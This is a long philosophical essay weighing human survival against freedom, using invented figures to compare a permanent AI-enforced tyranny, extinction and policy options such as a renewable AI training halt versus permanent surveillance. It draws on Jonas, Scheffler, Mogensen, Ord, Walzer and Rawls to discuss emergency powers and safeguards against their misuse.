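AI police and soldiers who never age or change sides could make a tyranny permanent. To see how much that matters, suppose humanity's future lasts 1,000 centuries, and that a free century is worth 1 unit and a century under tyranny 0.2. A tyranny that lasts ten centuries then loses 8 of the 1,000 units. If resistance either keeps everyone free or kills everyone, it is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 0.8%. A permanent tyranny loses 800 units, so resisting it is worthwhile at any risk below 80%.

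| Chance that the tyranny is permanent (otherwise it lasts ten centuries) | Largest extinction risk worth running to avoid it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 40.4% |
| 100% | 80% |

Russell's argument is strong if the regime is very unlikely to be permanent, but even a 10% chance of permanence raises the acceptable risk more than tenfold. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, and the figure in the bottom row would be above 100%.

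The value of 0.2 is invented, and nobody could estimate the chance of permanence precisely. The calculation also assumes that reducing one danger increases the other, which may be less true of AI than it was of the Cold War. A race to build superintelligence could raise the risks of both extinction and permanent tyranny.

### Survival as a certain kind of life

A permanent tyranny is better than extinction only if human survival has some value without freedom. Some philosophers who care a great deal about survival think its value depends on how people live.

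Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, says people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thinks people may gamble with their own lives, but not with humanity's existence or essence. Critics accuse him of tolerating benevolent tyranny because in *The Imperative of Responsibility* he considers whether a well-meaning, well-informed autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy.

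The word "genuine" gives Jonas a partial defence. He thought the capacity to take responsibility is central to being human, so a regime that permanently removed it would fail his test, though a temporary autocracy that left it intact could pass. His rule is less helpful when every option endangers either humanity's existence or its essence, since he forbids risking either. Someone deciding whether to found the inspectorate would face that choice.

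The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a less demanding account. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many of them to lose interest in much of what they do. Someone working on a cancer treatment that needs another fifty years would have little reason to continue, and even teaching or writing might seem less worthwhile. Much of what people value therefore depends on strangers who will live after them.

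Later generations living under a dictatorship could finish developing a cancer treatment begun today, but they couldn't continue a campaign for a free press. Scheffler's account therefore implies that survival without freedom would save some of today's projects and ruin others. He wants humanity to continue in conditions that allow people to flourish, so he has no reason to treat bare survival as enough. His argument also works better for the next few centuries than for the distant future, since hardly anyone gives up their work on learning that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable.

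Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacities for language, moral reasoning, art and science. People can want humanity to continue for this reason without wanting as many humans as possible, just as they can want blue whales to survive without wanting to fill the oceans with them. Past tyrannies didn't destroy these capacities; even in Soviet labour camps, prisoners composed poems. Frick's view therefore gives a strong reason to prefer an ordinary tyranny to extinction.

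The wish to conserve humanity gives much less reason to preserve people whose rulers have redesigned them so that they can't question anything. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive now. Others might accept very different descendants if each change came about for good reasons. People whom a dictator had designed to love him would probably fail both tests, however happy they were.

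### Whether a future could be worse than none

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some of them imply that human survival could be bad overall, even if most people were happy. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how two plausible premises lead to an extreme version:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
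- However many good lives a future adds, enough lives that are only just not worth living would outweigh them.

He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that the ranking is never circular, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

Suppose ten tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, and enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any number of happy ones. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten million, which contradicts the first premise. The same is true for any number in place of a million, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh a trillion happy ones, and one tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives. One tortured life therefore outweighs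 a trillion happy ones, or any other number.

The argument seems to imply that it would be better if nobody else were ever born, since somebody in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life. Mogensen doesn't ask readers to accept that conclusion, and he notes that the threshold for such a life could be so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. The argument also ranks outcomes, not actions, and people may have independent duties to conserve humanity. Believing that the future will be bad certainly doesn't make it permissible to kill the people alive today.

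The conclusion gives strict priority to preventing extreme suffering rather than extinction, and it has the same trouble with tiny risks as strict priority for survival.

Some people support the conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. A few citizens learn this and leave. Mogensen sympathizes with them, but thinks the story shows that it is wrong to use the child in this way, not that her suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. He no longer has the same reaction if he imagines she lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery. The same distinction applies to the inspectorate. Someone could think the future it protects is good and still think it wrong to impose the sacrifices it requires on people who never agreed to them.

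Milder suffering-focused views give suffering a large but finite weight. A future with 900 units of happiness and 200 of suffering is better than nothing as long as a unit of suffering counts for less than 4.5 times as much as a unit of happiness. Survival can also be bad on average without giving suffering strict priority, as in MacAskill and Assadi's case, where value has an upper limit but no lower one.

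### Keeping options open

A natural reply to this uncertainty is that humanity should survive for now and decide later, because extinction can't be reversed. If our descendants discover that their civilization does more harm than good, they can still stop having children or stay out of space.

Suffering-focused writers answer that people are least likely to stop in the futures where stopping would matter most. Cruel or indifferent rulers won't hold a careful debate on whether their civilization should continue. Suppose survival leads to one of these three futures:

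| Future | Chance | Value if it continues | Would the people in charge stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people run a good civilization | 60% | 100 | No |
| Careful people discover that theirs does more harm than good | 10% | −50 | Yes |
| Cruel or indifferent rulers are in charge | 30% | −300 | No |

Without the option to stop, the expected value of survival is 60 − 5 − 90, or −35. The option raises it only to −30, because only the careful people use it. If the cruel rulers also stopped, the expected value would be +60.

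These numbers were chosen to make the future look bad, but the answer is a good one. Keeping options open has some value, since later generations may know things that would change everyone's mind, but it can't make up for a future controlled by the wrong people. It is also a poor argument for putting survival before freedom, because a tyranny that nobody can remove takes away humanity's options almost as completely as extinction does. Writers who doubt the value of these options usually want more work on preventing the worst futures, and they don't recommend making extinction more likely.

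### The case that survival is good on balance

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept, for the same reason, that the option to stop is worth little. They still think preventing extinction is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spreading through space, and can't tell whether the result would be good. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives not worth living. Wild animals are far more numerous, with at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth. The model gives a positive result if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative one if the weight is the square root of that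 number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human on the first method and a thousandth on the second, and nobody knows how to choose between them.

Their main argument is more general. People or AIs with the power to shape the future will probably want some things we value and some we are indifferent to. They are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. If some of the future's resources go to good things, many to neutral ones and hardly any to deliberate cruelty, the future's total value should be positive.

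The weakness of this argument is that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves point out that factory farming comes from a desire to eat meat, not to hurt animals. Future people might treat conscious AIs the same way, using them as tools without considering their experiences. The argument is a good reason to think a future full of deliberate torture is unlikely, but a weaker reason to think happiness will outweigh suffering.

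They add that if humans die out, whatever settles space instead might do worse. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller disasters and promote peace and cooperation between countries, which makes the future better as well as longer. These benefits depend heavily on the measure, though. A treaty on dangerous viruses may well have them, but an inspectorate that punishes dissent could make the future longer and worse.

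Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the value of preventing extinction ranges from about neutral on some views to extremely positive on others. That seems reasonable for extinction risk in general, but it doesn't follow that a particular way of preventing extinction is worth the sacrifices it requires.

### Aversion to risk

In an expected value calculation, a chance of a wonderful future and an equal chance of an equally terrible one cancel out. Many people would give the terrible future more weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that longtermists should too, and that this could lead them to favor hastening extinction. Most longtermists would find that conclusion appalling, so his point is mainly a challenge to their argument.

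A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak shows how this could happen. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, with extinction worth 0. The expected value of survival is +40. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, which is 200, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. If a cautious person squares the probability, 70% becomes 49%, and the value of survival is

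−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

Extinction is then slightly better. With a 5% chance of the terrible future instead of 30%, the same method gives +80.5. At this level of caution, survival is worse than extinction only if the chance of the terrible future is above about 29%.

Pettigrew thinks that someone who chooses on behalf of others should respect their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh reply that it isn't clear why other people's attitudes to risk should matter at all in such a choice. They add that what we do now affects who will be born, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution we could respect. They also argue that even someone who should be very cautious shouldn't work to hasten extinction.

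Their point about future people is persuasive, but it doesn't cover people alive today, many of whom would reject a 30% chance of a terrible future. Choosing extinction also wouldn't guarantee an outcome with a value of 0, because an attempt to cause it would kill billions of people and, if it failed, the survivors might build a much worse society. Caution is a better reason to make the terrible future less likely than to choose extinction, for instance by refusing to create powers that nobody can remove.

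### How population ethics changes the verdict

Mogensen asks in a survey whether a world in which humanity survives beyond some date is better than one with the same past in which it doesn't. The comparison includes every being whose interests matter, including animals and any conscious AIs. Counting them can make extinction look less bad. An engineered plague, for example, might kill all humans but spare most animals. The philosopher Paul Taylor wrote that other living things would probably greet our disappearance with a "hearty 'Good riddance!'"

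The survey covers many theories in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The next table applies simple versions of a few of them to two invented futures, each with 100 lives. A life worth 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. In the free future, 90 people have lives worth 10 and the other 10 have terrible lives worth −20. In the comfortable tyranny, everyone has a life worth 3. Past lives were worth 4 on average.

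| Rule for judging a future | Free future compared with extinction | Comfortable tyranny compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's wellbeing | Better (+700) | Better (+300) |
| Count only how far each life is above or below a critical level of 5 | Better (+200) | Worse (−200) |
| Take the average of all past and future lives | Better | Worse |
| Count bad lives against a future and good lives for nothing | Worse (−200) | Equal (0) |
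| Add up wellbeing, but let nothing make up for a life worth −20 | Worse | Better (+300) |

People in the tyranny have lives worth living on every row, yet two of the rules rank their future below extinction. Under the last rule, the free future is worse than extinction because of ten people, while the tyranny is better. So someone who cares most about preventing terrible suffering might support an inspectorate that could prevent it, while someone who uses a critical level might prefer extinction to the same regime.

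Simplified versions can misrepresent a theory. Mogensen, for instance, argues that giving bad lives more importance than good ones when deciding whether to create people doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. The table also leaves out information needed to apply other theories. Perfectionists value achievements such as science and art, so they would ask what each society created.

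None of these theories has won general agreement, and a government can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter. But the free future does better than the tyranny on three of the five rules, and without the ten terrible lives it would do at least as well on all five. Preventing terrible lives in a free society is therefore a safer goal than working out whether a tyranny would be better than nothing.

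### Three judgements about one regime

Suppose a comfortable but permanent tyranny guarantees human survival. Someone defending it might say that life under it is worth living, that its future is better than extinction, or that founding it was the right decision. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but each needs its own.

Life is probably worth living if the people who live it are healthy, have friends and are glad to have been born. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that someone can see their life as worth living even if it contains more bad than good. People's contentment also doesn't show that a policy made them better off than another would have, since most of them would never have been born under the other policy.

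Whether a future is better than extinction depends on everyone who would live in it, at every stage. Its citizens' happiness might rest on the suffering of billions of animals or conscious AIs. But if a regime made its first subjects miserable and collapsed after a century, the long free future that followed could make survival well worth having. Bertrand Russell hoped the Communist world would go this way.

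Whether founding the regime was right depends on what else people could have done. Under the rule that adds up wellbeing, the free future is worth 700 and the tyranny 300. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving in freedom without the regime, founding it replaced an expected value of 630 with a certain 300. That was a bad choice, even though the tyranny was better than extinction. Founding the regime would have been the better choice only if the chance of surviving in freedom was below about 43%, and even then the founders would have had to justify imposing it on people who refused.

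A historian visiting the regime a thousand years later could ask its citizens whether they were glad to be alive, and could inspect its farms and computers for hidden suffering. She would find it much harder to learn whether humanity would have survived without the regime. She would meet only survivors, and the regime would have every reason to teach them that there had been no other way to survive.

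## Choosing a rule and applying it to one decision

The founders of such a regime can't wait a thousand years to see how it turns out. Anyone who has to weigh survival against other goals needs a rule that works beforehand, on estimates. A strategist could adopt at least six:

- Strict priority. Choose the option with the best chance of survival, and use other values only to break ties.
- Strict priority with a tolerance. Do the same, but treat small differences in risk as ties.
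- A ceiling. Reject every option whose risk is above a fixed limit, then choose among the rest by other values.
- Expected value. Choose the option whose expected value is highest.
- Rights with an emergency exception. Don't take away basic rights for the sake of other benefits, except in an emergency that nothing milder can meet.
- Priority in time. Make humanity safe first, and leave large, irreversible choices until later.

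### Three options

Suppose a group of governments has to choose a policy on advanced AI. Option A sets no new limits. Option B halts the training of more capable systems, uses inspectors to check compliance, and ends unless parliaments renew it. Option C sets up permanent state surveillance of everyone. Extinction is worth 0, and all the numbers are invented.

| Option | Chance of survival | Value of the surviving future | Expected value |
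|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new limits | 90% | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| B: inspected, renewable halt | 94% | 0.98 | 0.921 |
| C: permanent surveillance state | 94.1% | 0.60 | 0.565 |

Under strict priority, the choice is C. Choosing C over B means giving up nearly 39% of the future's value to raise the chance of avoiding extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The other rules all favor B, but each would favor a different option under different conditions.

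| Rule | Choice | When the choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | C | To B, if the halt were at least as safe as C |
| Strict priority, ignoring differences of up to 0.5 points | B | To C, if the tolerance were below 0.1 points |
| Ceiling of 7% on risk | B | To A, if the ceiling were 10% or higher |
| Expected value | B | To A, if the halt cost more than about 4.3% of the future's value |
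| Rights with an emergency exception | B | To a temporary form of C, in an emergency that B couldn't meet |
| Priority in time | B | To A, if the halt were likely to become permanent |

This agreement is weaker support for B than it looks, because B is almost as safe as C and almost as free as A. A real decision may not include an option like that.

### Where a tolerance and a ceiling break down

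A tolerance for small differences in risk can give these governments circular preferences. Suppose they ignore differences of up to four percentage points. They prefer A to B because A's future is better and the difference in risk is small enough to ignore. They prefer B to C for the same reason. But they prefer C to A because C's risk is 4.1 points lower, which is too much to ignore. If officials compare A with B first and then compare the winner with C, they choose C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B, so whoever chooses the order of comparisons can get any of the three.

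Four points is a lot to ignore, but a tolerance of half a point has the same problem when there are more options. If we add two weaker versions of the halt, with survival at 93.6% and 93.2% and slightly better futures, each weaker version beats the one before it, but the original halt beats the weakest.

The governments could avoid the circle by shortlisting every option within half a percentage point of the safest and choosing the best future on the list. They would then pick the halt with 93.6% survival. But if somebody proposed an even harsher surveillance state with 94.2% survival, the cut-off would rise to 93.7%, and the governments would go back to the original halt because of a proposal nobody wanted. Small risks could also still add up, since giving up 0.4 points at each of ten reviews would lose four points, the whole benefit of the halt.

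Ignoring small probabilities has a different weakness. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) imagines an official who puts pedestrians' safety strictly above passengers' satisfaction and is considering a higher speed limit. Raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm to pedestrians, and keeping it has a 45% chance of doing 2 units. The expected harm is 1 unit for raising it and 0.9 for keeping it, so under strict priority she should keep it. Lee-Stronach lets her ignore the 0.1% chance as too improbable. Raising the limit then counts as harmless to pedestrians, so she raises it. That fits many people's intuitions, but she has chosen the option with more expected harm to pedestrians. Extinction is the same kind of danger, improbable on many estimates and enormous if it happens. A cut-off that varies with the stakes helps only if officials set it very low for extinction.

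A ceiling on total risk avoids circles, but its verdict depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

| Ceiling on risk | Options that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or higher | A, B and C | A |
| At least 6%, but below 10% | B and C | B |
| At least 5.9%, but below 6% | C | C |
| Below 5.9% | None | No answer |

Lowering the ceiling from 6% to 5.9% replaces a temporary halt with a permanent surveillance state. The bottom row is a bigger problem, because people most need a rule when every option is dangerous. Suppose the risks were 30% under A, 20% under B and 19.9% under C. A 7% ceiling would rule out all three. Governments that then took the safest option would be following strict priority and would choose C. If they fell back on expected value, they would choose B, but they would then be using expected value rather than the ceiling to make the hardest decisions.

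### How far expected value depends on guesses

Expected value always gives an answer, and its rankings are never circular. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose values such as the 0.98 and the 0.60. An official who likes surveillance might say that people under option C would be healthy and safe, so their future is worth 0.98 too. C's expected value would then be 0.922, just above B's. Someone who thinks a life without privacy is barely worth living might choose 0.20.

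It often helps to work backwards to find the value C's future would need for C to win, which is at least 0.979. Permanent surveillance of everybody would have to be almost exactly as harmless as a halt that parliaments can end. Hardly anyone believes that, so people who disagree widely about the value of privacy can still agree to reject C.

The choice between A and B is much closer, as the next table shows. Each row changes only what it mentions.

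| Change | Best option |
|---|---|
| The halt costs more than 4.3% of the future's value | A |
| Survival with the halt is below 91.8% | A |
| Survival without new limits is above 92.1% | A |
| Permanent surveillance costs less than 2.1% of the future's value | C |
| Survival is only 50% under A and 55% under B | C |

A government that chooses B should therefore focus on finding out how much the halt would cost and how much safety it would add. Refining the figures for C would waste time unless AI turned out to be as dangerous as in the last row.

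In that row, maximizing expected value requires a permanent surveillance state even if most people refuse it. Under this rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh the loss of liberty, regardless of who loses it or whether they agreed. People who object to that want some limit on what governments may do, whatever the expected value.

### Safety first, large choices later

Toby Ord's strategy for humanity puts safety first in a sequence of three phases: reach existential security, hold a Long Reflection, and then achieve humanity's potential. *What is existential security*, a post that collects the main passages on the subject from his book, quotes his description of the first phase as reaching a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". This requires people to escape the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards.

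Keeping the risk low isn't enough. At 1% per century, humanity would survive for another 100 centuries on average, which Ord points out is only 5% of the time it has already lasted. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.46%. Ord therefore wants a "strict risk budget" for the whole future, which each generation uses carefully. The post adds that the risk could also stay constant if it were tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

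The same arithmetic gives a less reassuring result for option B. If the risk is 6% this century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has only about a 54% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk instead halves each century, the chance is 88%. So the halt's effect on this century's risk may matter less than whether people use the time to reduce later risks.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord says the Long Reflection could last for centuries. People would discuss how to govern other planets, whether all humans should keep sharing certain qualities, and whether to create a unified future or let many different ones develop. Nobody would have to hurry, because the danger would be over.

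Ord's strategy secures survival first, but it doesn't require survival to be worth more than everything else. Drivers fasten their seat belts before they set off without thinking the belt matters more than the journey. His strategy is also much harder to use in defence of tyranny, provided people take its second phase, the Long Reflection, seriously. Someone who only minimized existential risk could still choose Option C, because it keeps 60% of the future's value and so probably isn't an existential catastrophe. But a permanent surveillance state would ruin the Long Reflection, because people who knew that the authorities were always listening couldn't debate freely or dismantle the system if they decided against it.

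Under this rule, the first phase might never end, because a government can always say that the world isn't quite safe yet. Ord acknowledges part of this problem when he tells Fitch that if people take to heart that they can never fail even once, institutions may "protectively overreach" without anyone noticing, and damage humanity's potential in another way. Priority in time therefore needs a test for when the first phase is over, and the people who hold the emergency powers shouldn't apply that test.

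Some large choices also can't wait for a Long Reflection. Whoever trains the first superintelligence will have to give it some values or leave them to chance. An aligned superintelligence might help people get through centuries of argument in a few years, but its owners might then decide whose arguments counted.

### Emergencies that override rights

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of when an emergency can override people's rights. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he uses Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Neither condition is enough alone, since a close military defeat may be an ordinary misfortune, such as the loss of a province, and a horrifying danger may be years away. Even when both conditions hold, leaders may violate the rights of innocent people only if they have no other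 reasonable way to avert the disaster. The victims still have their rights, and Walzer thinks leaders who override them commit a crime and have to bear the guilt.

Walzer's main example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attack, and at night they couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer thinks a Nazi victory would have been so terrible, and was so close, that the decision to bomb German cities could be justified. But the bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and most of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Russian and American war efforts had opened up other ways to win, but the raids on cities went on until the spring of 1945.

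Churchill had also declared the emergency too early. In 1939, when there was hardly any fighting in western Europe, he told the cabinet that a "supreme emergency" entitled Britain to violate Norway's neutrality and cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Britain mined Norwegian waters on April 8, 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

The history of the atomic bomb is closer to AI. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they discovered that the Germans had made little progress. This removed their reason for the project, but by then other people were in charge of it, and the work continued.

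Philosophers disagree about whether Walzer's conditions are strict enough. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine as "tightly cabined". Primoratz (2011) calls it vague and proposes a much stricter version, under which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, stretches the doctrine, arguing that it can justify some terrorism against innocent people. Primoratz reports that Walzer later accepted that terrorism might be justified against a threat of genocide, but denied that any recent terrorists had faced one.

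A chapter on Walzer, *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could use the exemption too. The same question is a good test for AI policy. If the United States may sabotage a Chinese data centre because it sincerely believes the project there could end the world, China may sabotage an American one on the same grounds. A leader who would reject this argument from a rival shouldn't use it to justify their own actions.

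Option C fails Walzer's conditions. The halt is another way to reduce the danger, a 10% risk is serious but not obviously imminent, and permanent surveillance would outlast the emergency. His conditions may be too strict for milder measures, since he was writing about killing innocent people. For example, a lesser emergency could justify searching homes for a month.

Closeness is also hard to use as a test for AI, because there may be no time to act between the first clear sign of danger and the catastrophe. A better test is whether this is the last moment when the measure can still work. If a halt would be just as effective in two years, there is no emergency yet. Anyone who uses this test has to explain why waiting would make the measure fail, because otherwise the test could justify acting at any time.

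### Putting liberty first

The American philosopher John Rawls gave strict priority to certain basic liberties. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981) lists them as freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. A government may limit one of these only for the sake of basic liberties, not to make everyone better off in other ways. It may still regulate them, as a chairman regulates debate by making people speak in turn, but banning the defense of a particular doctrine counts as a restriction.

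This priority holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society's culture, institutions and wealth would allow people to exercise these liberties if the political will existed. Rawls thought the United States clearly met this test. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* explains that in societies that don't meet it, the bar on trading liberty for other benefits may not apply.

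A grave danger doesn't by itself suspend the priority. Rawls distinguishes an emergency, which may threaten to destroy the state, from a constitutional crisis, in which free institutions can no longer work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. Only a constitutional crisis can justify restricting political speech, and then only more or less temporarily. He points out that the United States held free elections in 1862–64, during the Civil War, and concludes that no moment in its history has justified such a restriction.

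Rawls also rejects a formula that the US Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis*, a 1951 case about leaders of the Communist Party. Judges were to ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified limiting speech. That is an expected value calculation, and its results are alarming when the evil is extinction. Suppose a pamphlet against option B has a one-in-10,000 chance of persuading parliaments to end the halt, and ending it adds four percentage points to the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the pamphlet causes 32,000 deaths on average, and a court could easily ban it under the *Dennis* formula. For Rawls, the danger is the reason people must be free to discuss the decision. His example is a democracy considering whether to give up its nuclear weapons while an autocratic rival keeps its own. Disarming might be very dangerous, but he thinks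 citizens must be able to argue for it.

He seems to be right about the pamphlet, even if survival is all that matters. Its author may have noticed that the halt isn't working. Parliaments that ban all criticism of a measure before renewing it also don't learn whether anyone still supports it.

A supporter of option C could point out that Rawls allows limits on liberty that prevent a greater loss of liberty, and that extinction would end every liberty. But Rawls allows such limits only when there is no alternative, and option B is an alternative. He would also accept only a suspension of liberty meant to preserve free institutions, whereas C abolishes them. Rawls's rule probably permits option B, because running a large computer cluster isn't on his list of basic liberties. It would not permit B if the inspectors started to censor political argument about AI.

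Strict priority for liberty could be as extreme as strict priority for survival. If Rawls had applied it to probabilities, the smallest threat to a basic liberty would outweigh any chance of extinction. But as Lee-Stronach notes, Rawls didn't apply his ranking to decisions under risk. His theory is more useful for deciding what governments may not do than for comparing the dangers of the policies it permits.

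### Using two rules in order

The best rule for a case like this combines two of the six. Governments should first exclude any measure that permanently removes basic liberties, and allow a temporary removal only in an emergency that no milder measure can address. They should then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value, and publish their estimates so that critics can vary them. Here the first step excludes C, and B has the highest expected value of the options that remain.

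This rule has a serious drawback. If AI were so dangerous that the chance of survival was 50% under A and 55% under B, C would have the highest expected value, but the rule would forbid it. Someone who believes we are in that situation will find this hard to accept. The rule would still allow a surveillance system that expired every two years unless parliaments renewed it. C is better than that system only if people would wrongly let it lapse, and C's supporters would have to show that this is a greater danger than never being able to end the surveillance.

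### Who may decide, and for how long

Séville, writing in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, says that the litmus test of a political order is how it both enables and constrains the authorities in extreme circumstances. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* describes three models for dealing with an emergency. Governments can rely on ordinary law, use a temporary regime of special powers whose conditions the constitution sets in advance to make abuse less likely, or act outside the law on the principle that "necessity knows no law". The German chancellor used those words in August 1914 to defend the invasion of Belgium, which was the quickest way to attack France but not the only way to protect Germany.

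Ordinary law is enough for many AI safety measures, such as licences and inspections. For anything that suspends basic liberties, the model with conditions fixed in advance is the best, because people can agree on the conditions before they know who will hold the power and before they are frightened.

The temporary regime also has to leave the normal one intact. *Return to Status Quo Ante*, an article on pandemic measures, argues that the political processes an emergency interrupts are the only source of legitimate decisions, so returning to them is as necessary as ending the danger. Emergency powers should therefore not extend to parliament, the courts or the press.

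No single body should estimate the risk, declare the emergency, use the powers and decide when they end. Scientists outside the government can publish the estimates, and an elected parliament can declare the emergency. Judges can check whether the government has stated a figure and considered milder measures, and whether the legal conditions still hold, even if they can't say whether a 10% risk estimate is correct. Each renewal could require a new vote and a larger majority than the last. People who can't vote also need a voice, and Ord suggests ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords, and some way to hold them to account.

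Whether option B is worth having can depend on these safeguards. Suppose the halt could turn into option C, which would reduce the value of its future from 0.98 to 0.60. B is then better than A only if the chance of this happening is below about 6%.

| Version of the halt | Chance of survival | Chance it turns into C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 94% | 20% | 0.850 |
| Strong safeguards | 94% | 3% | 0.910 |
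| Strong safeguards that make it less effective | 93% | 3% | 0.901 |
| No halt (option A) | 90% | – | 0.900 |

In this example it is worth giving up about one percentage point of survival to make sure that the halt can end.

### Signs of misuse

People who want power have an obvious reason to talk about survival, since it makes every objection look petty. Some signs should make a listener suspicious:

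- They don't state a probability. Nobody can check a danger that is only "grave" or "existential". In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that some people avoid numbers because they don't want to be "pinned down", and adds that he would love to be.
- They give the size of the danger but not the size of the reduction. A 10% risk of extinction is a reason to look for good measures. It says nothing about whether this measure would lower the risk to 6% or to 9.999%.
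- There is no end date, and nobody can name an event that would end the measure.
- The proposer gains power from it, especially if the proposer also judges whether the danger continues.
- They leave out the milder option. Someone who compares C only with A can present permanent surveillance as the only alternative to doing nothing.
- The measure stays the same while the reasons change. Churchill proposed mining Norway's waters soon after the war began. He then supported sending troops across Norway to help Finland against the Soviet Union, which would also have stopped the ore. When Finland made peace, he went back to the mines.
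- They treat critics as part of the danger. The American socialist Eugene Debs received a ten-year prison sentence for a speech against the First World War.

None of these signs shows that the danger is imaginary. A health minister who asks for quarantine powers during a plague would gain power, but may also be right that the powers are needed. Parliament can give them to an independent agency instead, set them to expire in three months, and see whether the minister still supports them.
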